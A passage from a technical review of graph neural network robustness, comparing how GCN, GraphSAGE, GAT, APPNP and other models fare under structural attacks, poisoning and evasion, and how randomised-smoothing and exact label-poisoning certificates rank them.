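PR-BCD was also weak here. Against GCN, it did far less damage than SGA and hardly more than L¹D-RND. Against GraphSAGE, it did less damage than L¹D-RND, so GraphSAGE's low misclassification rate under PR-BCD is poor evidence of robustness. SGA's result deserves more weight because the edges it found did more damage to both models. SGA doesn't always make GCN look more robust than GraphSAGE, though. On PubMed, five changes by SGA caused GCN to misclassify 54.8% of targets and GraphSAGE 36.5%.

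A milder version of the same problem appears on Citeseer. The next table shows the percentage misclassified after four changes in the evasion test.

| Attack | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 64.7 | 49.7 |
| FGA | 56.5 | 51.5 |
| Nettack | 58.9 | 62.3 |

Testing with PR-BCD alone would show GraphSAGE 15 points ahead of GCN. But when each model is judged by the attack that harms it most, they are only about two points apart, well within the variation between runs. Under Nettack, GraphSAGE's overall lead in this benchmark comes largely from PubMed, where it is 16 points ahead of GCN after four changes, compared with only one point on Cora.

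### Which attacks carry over to other models

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of how well attacks transfer between the families, using Metattack with a budget of 5% of the edges. Their adversarial transferability rate (ATR) is high when an attack computed on another model does much less damage than one computed on the target model.

Attacks computed on GAT transferred best, while those computed on other models generally transferred poorly. GAT and APPNP were the most resistant to transferred attacks, and GCN was highly vulnerable to them.

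The success of attacks transferred from GAT suggests that a GCN is not the best surrogate for an attacker who doesn't know the target model. However, GAT's attention ignores absent edges, and Wu and colleagues don't explain how they computed gradients for those edges. Their method could affect how well the attack transfers.

The high rates for GAT and APPNP as targets mean that an attack on either model loses much of its strength when it is made with the wrong surrogate. This helps a defender who can keep the architecture secret, but it doesn't show that either model would withstand an attack made for it.

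Wu and colleagues' experiments with GCN depth show another problem with the measure. Attacks computed on a shallower GCN and used on a deeper one had negative ATRs, meaning they did more damage than attacks computed on the deeper model. An attacker who knows the deeper model could use the edges chosen on the shallower one, so the attack computed on the deeper model can't have been the worst case. Computing an attack on the right model is therefore not enough unless the search also works well on that model.

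### What adaptive attacks did to published defences

Research on defended models had already shown how misleading transferred attacks can be. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (NeurIPS 2022), Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by method. Before running any experiments, they picked seven, usually the most cited of each kind, and then designed adaptive attacks against them. Almost none of the original papers had tested their defences with adaptive attacks.

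The adaptive attacks lowered the defences' robustness scores by 40% on average, compared with attacks computed on a GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN tuned in the same way, and most of the others were hardly better.

The next table shows scores for global evasion attacks on Cora-ML. Each score combines accuracy over a range of attack budgets. A score of 0 means no advantage over an MLP, and 1 means perfect accuracy. Soft-Median-GDC, a defence by Geisler and colleagues, replaces GCN's weighted mean with a softened median. RobustGCN represents each node by a probability distribution instead of a single vector.

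| Model | Attack computed on GCN | Attack computed on the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RobustGCN | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| GCNJaccard | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GNNGuard | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GCN-SVD | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.40 | 0.29 |

All five defences score higher than GCN under the transferred attack, but three score lower than GCN under attacks generated against each defence. GNNGuard goes from almost twice GCN's score to less than three quarters of it. Soft-Median-GDC still has a real advantage over GCN, but it is less than half as large as under the transferred attack.

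The edges that worked best also differed between models. The strongest global attacks against GCN used nodes averaging about two links, while those against GCN-SVD used nodes averaging about 20. In targeted attacks, deletions made up 14% of the changes against GNNGuard and 2% of those against GCN. An attack computed on GCN would rarely include such changes.

Designing a first version of the new attacks took about half an hour for GCNJaccard and three days for GCN-SVD, whose low-rank approximation gives unstable gradients. The researchers replaced the approximation with a substitute that has more stable gradients while searching for edges to change, then tested those changes on the unmodified defence.

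### What this means for undefended models

None of the seven defences is among the eight models in this report, so the 40% figure doesn't carry over to these models. Some of the largest drops were in models that delete edges or filter the graph, which ordinary GNNs don't do. But the reason for the drops applies to any model that is sensitive to different edges than GCN is.

APPNP spreads its predictions with the same matrix $\hat{A}$ as GCN, so adversarial edges computed on a GCN should often hurt it too. The gap between transferred and adaptive attacks is plausibly larger for GAT, where attention scores set the weight of each false neighbour, and for GIN, where well-connected false neighbours can do the most harm. GraphSAGE probably lies in between. These are guesses from the update rules, and checking them would require adaptive attacks on all eight models under one set-up.

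Ngo and colleagues defend using a fixed surrogate. They argue that in practice neither side knows the other's model or strategy, so they exclude attacks tailored to a defence from their study. Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything and that transferred attacks matter for security. The two groups disagree about which test should count as evidence that a model is robust.

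Ngo and colleagues also found only marginal differences when they computed PR-BCD on the defended model instead of on a GCN. On Cora with five changes, the adaptive version misled ElasticGNN on 50.1% of targets and the fixed version on 50.4%. They compared the two versions only on ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, and RobustGCN has the smallest gap of the five defences in the table above, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ngo and colleagues might have found a much larger difference if they had tested GNNGuard.

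An attacker who doesn't know the model also has no reason to try only a GCN. GraphSAGE and GAT are well known, so an attacker could compute edges on several models and use the edges that fool most of them. A realistic test of an attack on an unknown model should therefore use several surrogates. Using a single GCN surrogate tests GCN fairly but is lenient on other models, because it assumes the attacker always guesses GCN.

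### Before or after training

Poisoning and evasion can also produce different rankings, even when the false edges are the same. The table shows Ngo and colleagues' results on Cora with five changes per target, again as the percentage misclassified.

| Model | FGA, evasion | FGA, poisoning | Nettack, evasion | Nettack, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 64.7 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 63.1 |
| GIN | 55.5 | 72.3 | 65.2 | 71.9 |
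| GraphSAGE | 55.3 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 70.9 |

Retraining on the altered graph hardly changes GCN's results, but it makes GIN 17 points worse under FGA, taking it from nine points ahead of GCN to seven points behind. Under Nettack, the three models are almost level in the evasion test, but GCN is clearly ahead after poisoning.

GIN and GraphSAGE may learn something harmful from the false edges, or retraining alone may change some of the predictions. The first trained model classified every target correctly, but some only narrowly. Retraining can flip such a node even on an unchanged graph, and this will happen more often in models whose predictions vary more between training runs. Retraining each model on the clean graph and counting how many targets change would show how much of the increase comes from the attack.

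Switching from evasion to poisoning doesn't always change how the models rank. On ogbn-arxiv, GraphSAGE outperforms GCN under PR-BCD but not under SGA, and this holds for both evasion and poisoning. Zhu and colleagues also found the same ranking of APPNP, GraphSAGE and GCN in both settings with Nettack.

Reusing evasion edges is also a fairly weak way to poison a graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that attacks that account for retraining, such as Metattack, almost always did more damage. Their own version, Meta-PGD, applies the gradient method PGD to Metattack's gradients and was often stronger still. The effect of reused edges can also depend on the model's random starting weights. Against ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaned-up graph, they worked only if the model was retrained from the same random seed. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by computing the edges on several models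 trained from different seeds.

The right setting depends on when the attacker can act. A fake-account detector faces poisoning if its owner retrains it every night on the current network, and evasion if its owner trains it once and then applies it to new activity. If both can happen, a comparison should include both attacks.

### One node or the whole graph

A global attack spreads its changes more thinly than a targeted attack. On the largest connected component of Cora, which has 2,485 nodes, a global budget of 5% allows about 250 false edges. Each edge touches two nodes, so at most about one node in five gets a false edge. In a targeted attack whose budget equals the target's degree, a target of average degree can get four.

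Global attacks therefore mainly test how reliable a model's predictions are when a few edges are wrong, and heavy targeted attacks test how reliable they are when a node has as many false neighbours as true ones. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. In Zhu and colleagues' poisoning tests on Citeseer, APPNP did better than GraphSAGE under Nettack but worse under Metattack.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of changes needed to flip a single target usually grew in proportion to its degree, whereas global attacks flipped nodes of all degrees about equally. A defender therefore can't use a ranking from Metattack to determine which model best protects one important, well-connected node.

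### The loss an attack tries to raise

A gradient attack tries to increase a number called its loss. Many attacks use cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. Cross-entropy works poorly for global attacks because it keeps rising for nodes that the model already misclassifies, so the attacker wastes changes on them.

Geisler and colleagues, who developed PR-BCD, proposed a loss that avoids this. If $\psi_v$ is the margin of node $v$, computed from the scores before the softmax, the attacker maximises the average of

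$$-\tanh(\psi_v).$$

Tanh is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. The table shows how much each loss changes when a node's margin drops slightly, in the two-class case.

| Margin | Cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (clearly wrong) | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 (clearly right) | 0.05 | 0.01 |

An attack that uses cross-entropy loss directs most of its edge changes at nodes the model already misclassifies, while one that uses the tanh loss directs most of them at nodes close to being misclassified. This affects comparisons between families, because the cross-entropy attack wastes more changes on a model that makes more errors on the clean graph. A poorly trained model could then appear to lose little accuracy under attack.

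The tanh loss works poorly when a model's scores are very large. With a margin of 30, both losses are practically flat, so their gradients give the attacker almost no information. GIN's sums can produce large scores, so it might look robust only because a gradient attack has stalled. Li and colleagues met a similar problem in SGA, where the surrogate's probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that the gradients vanished. They divided the scores by a constant larger than 1 before the softmax, which restores the gradients without changing the predictions. The same scaling could help in attacks on GIN.

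For an attack on a single node, the plain margin is enough. Mujkanovic and colleagues used it, or a version computed from probabilities, because a negative margin means the attack succeeded. Cross-entropy can be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one.

### Scale limits which attacks are possible

On a large graph, many attacks become too slow or need too much memory. FGA and PGD compute a gradient for every pair of nodes, which on ogbn-arxiv takes more than 100 gigabytes of memory. Nettack fit in memory but needed about 21 minutes per target for a single change, compared with 13 seconds for PR-BCD and half a second for SGA.

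SGA is fast because it searches only the edges within two hops of the target, plus a few promising new ones. PR-BCD's random blocks save memory but can be inefficient for a single target. On ogbn-arxiv, a random block of one million pairs would contain only about 12 that include the target. An attacker can avoid this by drawing the block only from pairs that do. If PR-BCD barely outperforms L¹D-RND, as in the table for ogbn-arxiv, the size and choice of the blocks are among the first things to check.

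### A minimum set of attacks

On small graphs, the most useful targeted attack is the simple greedy brute-force attack used by Mujkanovic and colleagues, which tries every possible change, keeps the most damaging one and repeats. Nettack and PGD rarely beat it. It needs no gradients, so it works on GAT without special treatment of absent edges and on AirGNN where the update rule gives no gradient. If the attacker changes only the target's own edges, the attack needs 2,484 predictions per change on Cora's largest component.

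| Test | Small graph, such as Cora | Large graph, such as ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, evasion | Greedy brute force on each model, plus Nettack | PR-BCD on each model, limited to the target's edges, plus SGA |
| Targeted, poisoning | Retrain on the same altered graphs, from several random seeds | The same, for fewer targets |
| Global, evasion | PGD on each model, with the tanh loss | PR-BCD on each model, with the tanh loss |
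| Global, poisoning | Metattack or Meta-PGD on each model | Retrain on the graphs altered by PR-BCD |
| Controls | Random changes and L¹D-RND | Random changes and L¹D-RND |

Once the altered graphs exist, testing every model on each of them takes little extra compute. Mujkanovic and colleagues did this and, for each model and budget, kept the result of the strongest attack, even if it was made for a different model. If an attack made for one model does more damage to a second model than the attack made for the second, the latter attack needs more tuning.

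Results from transferred attacks should be reported in a separate column, with the surrogate named. They are for readers concerned with attackers who don't know the model. A claim that one family is more robust than another in the worst case should be based on the strongest attack found for each model.

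## Scoring the models: accuracy under attack, accuracy lost and certificates

The choice of score can change the ranking even when the models, graph and attack stay the same. In Wu and colleagues' Metattack experiment on Cora, GraphSAGE had only the sixth-highest accuracy under attack of eight models, but it lost the smallest share of its accuracy. Rankings based on certificates don't depend on a particular attack, but they still depend on the graph and on what the attacker is allowed to change.

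### Accuracy kept and accuracy lost

If a model has accuracy $a_0$ on the clean graph and $a_b$ after an attack with budget $b$, the share of accuracy it lost is

$$\frac{a_0-a_b}{a_0}.$$

The table applies this formula to Wu and colleagues' results on Cora. All figures are percentages, and the models appear in order of the accuracy they kept when Metattack changed 10% of the edges.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 10% | Share lost at 10% | Share lost at 2% |
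|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirGNN | 76.6 | 67.6 | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| APPNP | 76.2 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 2.5 |
| GAT | 75.5 | 64.7 | 14.3 | 4.1 |
| GCN | 73.5 | 64.6 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| GIN | 70.2 | 60.5 | 13.8 | 2.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 66.2 | 60.3 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| SGC | 72.3 | 60.2 | 16.7 | 1.1 |
| ChebNet | 59.3 | 52.7 | 11.1 | 2.0 |

GraphSAGE loses the smallest share of its accuracy at 10% and ChebNet the second smallest, although ChebNet is the least accurate model both before and after the attack. Ranked this way, AirGNN drops from first to third, APPNP from second to fifth and GAT from third to seventh.

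The share of accuracy lost also depends heavily on the attack budget. At a 2% budget, GraphSAGE lost the most and SGC the least, the reverse of the result at 10%. GraphSAGE lost three points to the first 2% of changes and only three more to the next 8%.

An error in the clean accuracy, $a_0$, could produce this pattern, because every figure for accuracy lost depends on it. GraphSAGE scored 72.3% after random changes to 5% of the edges. If that were its true clean accuracy, it would have lost 16.6% at the 10% budget and would rank seventh instead of first.

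Accuracy under attack is the more useful score for choosing a model, because it shows how many predictions will still be right. However, it doesn't separate errors caused by the attack from ordinary ones. Accuracy lost measures only the attack's effect, so it is useful for studying a design, but only when the models compared have similar clean accuracy. Otherwise, a model can score well just because its clean accuracy was low.

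The choice of score matters less when the attack is strong and the gaps between models are large. In Zhu and colleagues' Nettack poisoning test on Cora, APPNP lost 19% of its clean accuracy, GraphSAGE 55%, GCN 78% and GAT 84%. Ranking the four by accuracy under attack gives the same order.

### The MLP as a baseline

Under a structural attack, a GNN is worth using only if it stays more accurate than an MLP, which ignores the graph and so loses no accuracy. The table shows that GNNs rarely did so when Zhu and colleagues poisoned the graph with Nettack. SVD is the low-rank defence that GCN-SVD uses, and H2GCN is another GNN that keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours'.

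| Graph | MLP | Best undefended GNN | Best defended GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 64.4 | 58.3 (APPNP) | 71.7 (GraphSAGE with SVD) |
| Citeseer | 70.6 | 56.1 (APPNP) | 67.8 (GraphSAGE with SVD) |
| PubMed | 86.1 | 79.4 (APPNP) | 86.1 (H2GCN with SVD) |
| Facebook | 57.8 | 49.4 (CPGNN) | 60.0 (GraphSAGE with SVD) |
| Patents | 30.0 | 25.0 (APPNP) | 28.9 (H2GCN with SVD) |

The MLP beat every undefended GNN on all five graphs. On Citeseer and the patent graph, it beat all 16 GNNs in the study, including the defended ones, even though the attacks did not account for the defences.

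These figures cover only nodes under attack. If an attacker reaches a share $p$ of the nodes that matter, a model's overall accuracy is roughly

$$(1-p)\,a_{\text{clean}}+p\,a_{\text{attacked}}.$$

Using Zhu and colleagues' figures for Cora, GCN falls below the MLP once $p$ exceeds 29%, GraphSAGE once it exceeds 39%, and APPNP with $\alpha=0.9$ once it exceeds 57%. Of the eight models, among those they tested, GAT is the best choice up to about 6%, GraphSAGE from there to 30%, and APPNP from 30% to 57%. On Citeseer, where the edges help less, GCN falls below the MLP at only 14%. These thresholds are rough because the calculation assumes that an attack on one node does not affect the others.

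GNNs can stay well ahead of an MLP under a weak attack. When Zhu and colleagues applied Metattack's changes after training instead of before, most models lost less than two points on average. GCN's clean accuracy on Cora is more than 18 points above the MLP's, so a loss of that size would leave most of its lead. Metattack is designed for poisoning, so applying its changes after training is a mild test of evasion.

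### Flipped predictions and margins

Ngo and colleagues counted errors only on nodes that the model had classified correctly before the attack. This error rate is close to the share of accuracy lost, but the two can differ when the model is retrained on the altered graph. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 nodes correctly and, after poisoning, gets ten of those wrong but six of the other 20 right. The attacker has flipped 12.5% of the correct predictions, but the user's overall accuracy has fallen only from 80% to 76%, a loss of 5% of its clean value.

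A researcher could compare models by counting flipped predictions only on nodes that every model classified correctly before the attack. All models then start at 100% accuracy on the same targets. But those nodes are easier than average, and the score doesn't reflect whether a model also classifies harder nodes correctly.

Margins can reveal damage before any prediction changes, but a higher average margin doesn't always mean fewer errors. For example, four nodes with margins of 3, 3, 3 and −0.1 have an average of 2.2 and one error, while four nodes with margins of 1 have a lower average and no errors.

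Turning the scores into probabilities doesn't make margins comparable between models whose scores differ in scale. Scores of 2 and 1 for two classes give a probability margin of 0.46. Multiplying all the model's scores by ten raises the margin to almost 1, although the same false edges would flip the prediction.

The smallest number of changes that flips a prediction does not have this problem. A certificate gives a lower limit on that number, and an attack gives only an upper limit, because a better attack might need fewer changes.

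### How randomised smoothing certifies a prediction

Randomised smoothing can certify almost any trained model, because it needs only the model's predictions. Zhu and colleagues used a version for graphs that Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann published in 2020. It works in four steps:

1. Make many noisy copies of the graph. In the main test, each existing edge disappears with probability 0.4, and each absent edge appears with probability 0.001.
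2. Run the model on every copy and take a vote on the node's class. The winner is the prediction of the "smoothed" model.
3. From the votes, estimate a lower limit for the winning class's share that holds with high confidence.
4. Calculate how far this share could fall, for any model at all, if an attacker changed a given number of edges before the noise. If the winning class would still have more than half the votes, the prediction is certified for that budget.

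The fourth step works because the clean and attacked graphs can produce the same noisy copies. Suppose the attacker adds one false edge. A noisy copy of the clean graph lacks this edge with probability 0.999, and a copy of the attacked graph lacks it with probability 0.4. In the worst case, the winning class gets its votes from copies without the edge as far as possible. If its share on the clean graph is $p>0.999$, its share after the attack is at least

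$$0.4+0.6\cdot\frac{p-0.999}{0.001}.$$

This exceeds one half only if $p$ is above 99.92%. If the attacker deletes one edge instead, the limit for $p>0.6$ is

$$0.001+0.999\cdot\frac{p-0.6}{0.4},$$

and a share of 80% is enough. With these noise settings, smoothing is therefore much better at certifying against deleted edges than against added ones, although Nettack's effective changes are nearly all additions.

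The noise is also heavy. A typical Cora node has about four true edges. The noise removes 40% of them and adds about 2.5 random ones, so roughly half the edges in a noisy copy are random. This favours models that rely on a node's own features. An MLP, which ignores edges, would predict the same class for a node on every copy and receive the largest certificate the method can provide.

### Certified results for APPNP, GraphSAGE, GAT and GCN

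Zhu and colleagues summarise the certificates in a single total. For each combination of added and deleted edges, they take the share of test nodes that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certificate for that combination. They add up these shares, leaving out the case where no edges change. The next table shows the totals for four of the eight models, with more detail for Cora.

| Model | Cora, smoothed accuracy (%) | Cora, added edges covered | Cora, deleted edges covered | Cora, total | Citeseer, total | Facebook, total | Patents, total |
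|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP, $\alpha=0.9$ | 72.0 | 1.86 | 8.52 | 10.11 | 9.87 | 8.90 | 3.54 |
| GraphSAGE | 79.6 | 0.13 | 2.43 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 6.98 | 0.70 |
| GAT | 79.8 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.61 | 1.29 | 4.30 | 0.28 |
| GCN | 74.4 | 0.06 | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.79 | 5.19 | 0.32 |

The columns for edges covered give the largest number of added or deleted edges that a certificate covers, averaged over correctly classified nodes. Even for GraphSAGE, the average is only 0.13 added edges.

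All six models that keep a node's own features separate had higher totals than GCN and GAT on every graph. Zhu and colleagues report that such models are up to 11.1 times more certifiably robust, but this figure compares APPNP with GCN on the patent graph, where both classify only about 27% of nodes correctly. On Cora, APPNP's total is 6.3 times GAT's. GraphSAGE's total is only 34% higher than GAT's on Cora and 23% higher than GCN's on Citeseer.

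The certified order also differs from the order under Nettack. Of the six models on Cora, CPGNN ranked second under Nettack and last by certificates, while GPRGNN did the reverse. This may be because the certificate applies to the smoothed model. It gives no guarantee for the original model deployed without the noise and the vote.

Smoothing ignores how the model works, so the true worst case can be much better than the certificate guarantees, and the gap differs between models. Smoothing certificates also cover only changes made after training. The high totals for APPNP support the view that a large $\alpha$ protects against false edges, but they don't measure exactly how much more robust one family is than another.

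### Exact certificates for poisoned labels

An exact certificate determines whether any attack within the budget can change a prediction, so differences between models can't come from one guarantee being looser than another. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) derives such certificates for an attacker who changes the labels of training nodes but not the edges or features.

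They used the fact that a very wide network, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same predictions as a simpler classifier called a support vector machine. This classifier compares nodes through the neural tangent kernel,

$$Q_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[\langle\nabla f_i,\nabla f_j\rangle\big],$$

where $\nabla f_i$ is the gradient of the prediction for node $i$ with respect to the network's weights, and the average runs over random starting weights. If $Q_{ij}$ is large, training on node $j$ also moves the prediction for node $i$. With two classes, the prediction for a node $t$ is the sign of

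$$\sum_i y_i\,c_i\,Q_{ti},$$

where $y_i=\pm1$ is the label of training node $i$ and $c_i\ge 0$ is a weight found in training. The graph and the GNN's design enter only through $Q$.

Changing a label also changes the weights $c_i$, because the model trains on the false label. Sabanayagam and colleagues replaced the training step with the conditions that every optimal set of weights must satisfy. They then rewrote the problem as linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, which standard software can solve. The prediction is certified if no permitted change to the labels flips the sign.

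The certificate has two versions. The sample-wise version lets the attacker choose a different set of false labels to attack each test node. In the collective version, the attacker must choose one set for the whole test set, as a real poisoner would. The next table gives collective results on two-class versions of three graphs, each with 20 labelled nodes, as the percentage of predictions guaranteed to stay unchanged under any one permitted attack.

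| Model | Cora-ML, 1 false label | Citeseer, 1 false label | Chameleon, 1 false label | Cora-ML, 10 false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4 | 65.6 | 69.6 | 8.4 |
| SGC | 88.8 | 69.2 | 69.6 | 8.4 |
| APPNP | 89.6 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 0.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4 | 75.2 | 64.4 | 12.0 |
| GIN | 81.6 | 72.4 | 42.8 | 13.2 |
| MLP | 66.0 | 65.2 | 40.0 | 17.2 |

No family leads on all three graphs. With one false label, APPNP is ahead on Cora-ML, GraphSAGE on Citeseer, and GCN and SGC on Chameleon. Many of the gaps are too small to interpret, because each figure is an average over five random draws with 50 test nodes each, and the results often vary by five to ten points between draws. Even when a certificate is exact about the attack, the results still depend on which nodes happened to be labelled.

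False edges can't harm the MLP, but it is the weakest model here when one label is false. A GNN can use a node's neighbours to make up for a wrong label. With ten of 20 labels false, the order reverses and the MLP comes first. On Cora-ML, lowering $\alpha$, which gives APPNP more information from the graph, improved its certified robustness up to intermediate budgets. Tuning for accuracy selected $\alpha=0$, whereas $\alpha=0.9$ made APPNP resistant to Nettack.

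SGC had a better average rank than GCN on every dataset for which Sabanayagam and colleagues calculated one. The gap was larger in a sample-wise test on the full six-class Citeseer graph with 120 labels. One false label lowered the share of nodes that were both correct and certified from 66.0% to 10.7% for GCN, but only from 65.3% to 35.3% for SGC. With two false labels, GCN had no certified nodes left, so an attacker could flip any one correct prediction in the test.

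Results at one budget also don't show how robustness declines as the budget grows. On two-class Cora-ML, GCN kept 46.8% of its predictions with three false labels and 41.6% with six, but only 8.4% with ten. Sabanayagam and colleagues don't know what causes the plateau between three and six. One possibility is that a moderate number of false labels can push almost every prediction into the same class, while predictions already in that class stay the same.

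The guarantees hold exactly for infinitely wide networks and with high probability for sufficiently wide ones, but the theory doesn't give a usable minimum width. Computing the guarantees also becomes very slow as the number of labels grows. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) made the calculation much faster under certain conditions, enough to certify wide networks on the image dataset CIFAR-10. A similar speedup for GNNs would make it possible to compare the families on larger graphs.

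### Why certificates for poisoned features are harder to compare

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* uses the same support vector machine for false features. Unlike false labels, false features change the kernel $Q$. The method therefore sets an upper and a lower limit for each entry of $Q$, which may allow combinations that no real attack could produce. Its guarantees are valid but not exact, and they can underestimate robustness more for some models than for others. According to the paper, SGC's strong results may come partly from tighter limits.

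GIN and GraphSAGE had the lowest certified accuracies of all the GNNs in these tests, which the paper links to summing neighbours' features. This is weak evidence against GraphSAGE as Hamilton and colleagues designed it, because the paper's kernel leaves out GraphSAGE's separate weights for a node's own features and its neighbours' features. The kernel corresponds to a model that adds the two together and uses the same weights for both. The label certificates use the same kernel, so they don't test separate weights either.

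### Bounds on the gap between training and test error

A third kind of guarantee concerns how well robustness on the training nodes carries over to the test nodes. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalization Bounds of GCNs for Adversarially Robust Node Classification*, studied attacks that slightly change the features of every node. They bounded the gap

$$\text{error on attacked test nodes}-\text{error on attacked training nodes}.$$

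They compared GCN with two kinds of residual connection. One carries information from each layer to the next. The other, which GCNII uses, returns to the initial features at every layer, much as APPNP returns to its initial predictions. If $\omega$ limits the size of the weight matrices and the graph matrix does not enlarge the features, the bounds for $L$ layers share a common factor and otherwise grow as follows:

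| Model | Growth with depth |
|---|---|
| GCN | $\omega^L$ |
| GCN with layer-to-layer residual | $\omega(\omega+1)^L$ |
| GCNII | $\omega^2\big[(1-\alpha)c^L+\alpha(1-\alpha)\sum_{l=0}^{L}c^l\big]$, with $c=1-\beta+\beta\omega$ |

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the initial features, and $\beta$ sets how strongly each layer's learned weights act. With six layers, $\omega=2$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the three values are 64, 1,458 and about 13. With $\omega=1$ instead, they are 1, 64 and 2.25, so plain GCN has the smallest bound. The theory therefore supports only the residual connection to the initial features, and that advantage depends on the size of the weights.

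In experiments with six-layer models and adversarial training, GCNII tended to have the smallest gap between training and test accuracy under attack, and a larger $\alpha$ reduced it further. But a small gap doesn't mean high accuracy, since a model that classifies only 30% of both the training and the test nodes correctly under attack has no gap.

Wen and colleagues' result can be consistent with AirGNN's premise that residual connections hurt nodes whose own features are false, because Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on a few badly corrupted nodes, while Wen and colleagues measured a gap after small changes to all nodes. Wen and colleagues leave false edges to future work, so their bounds give no reason to prefer APPNP or AirGNN under a structural attack.
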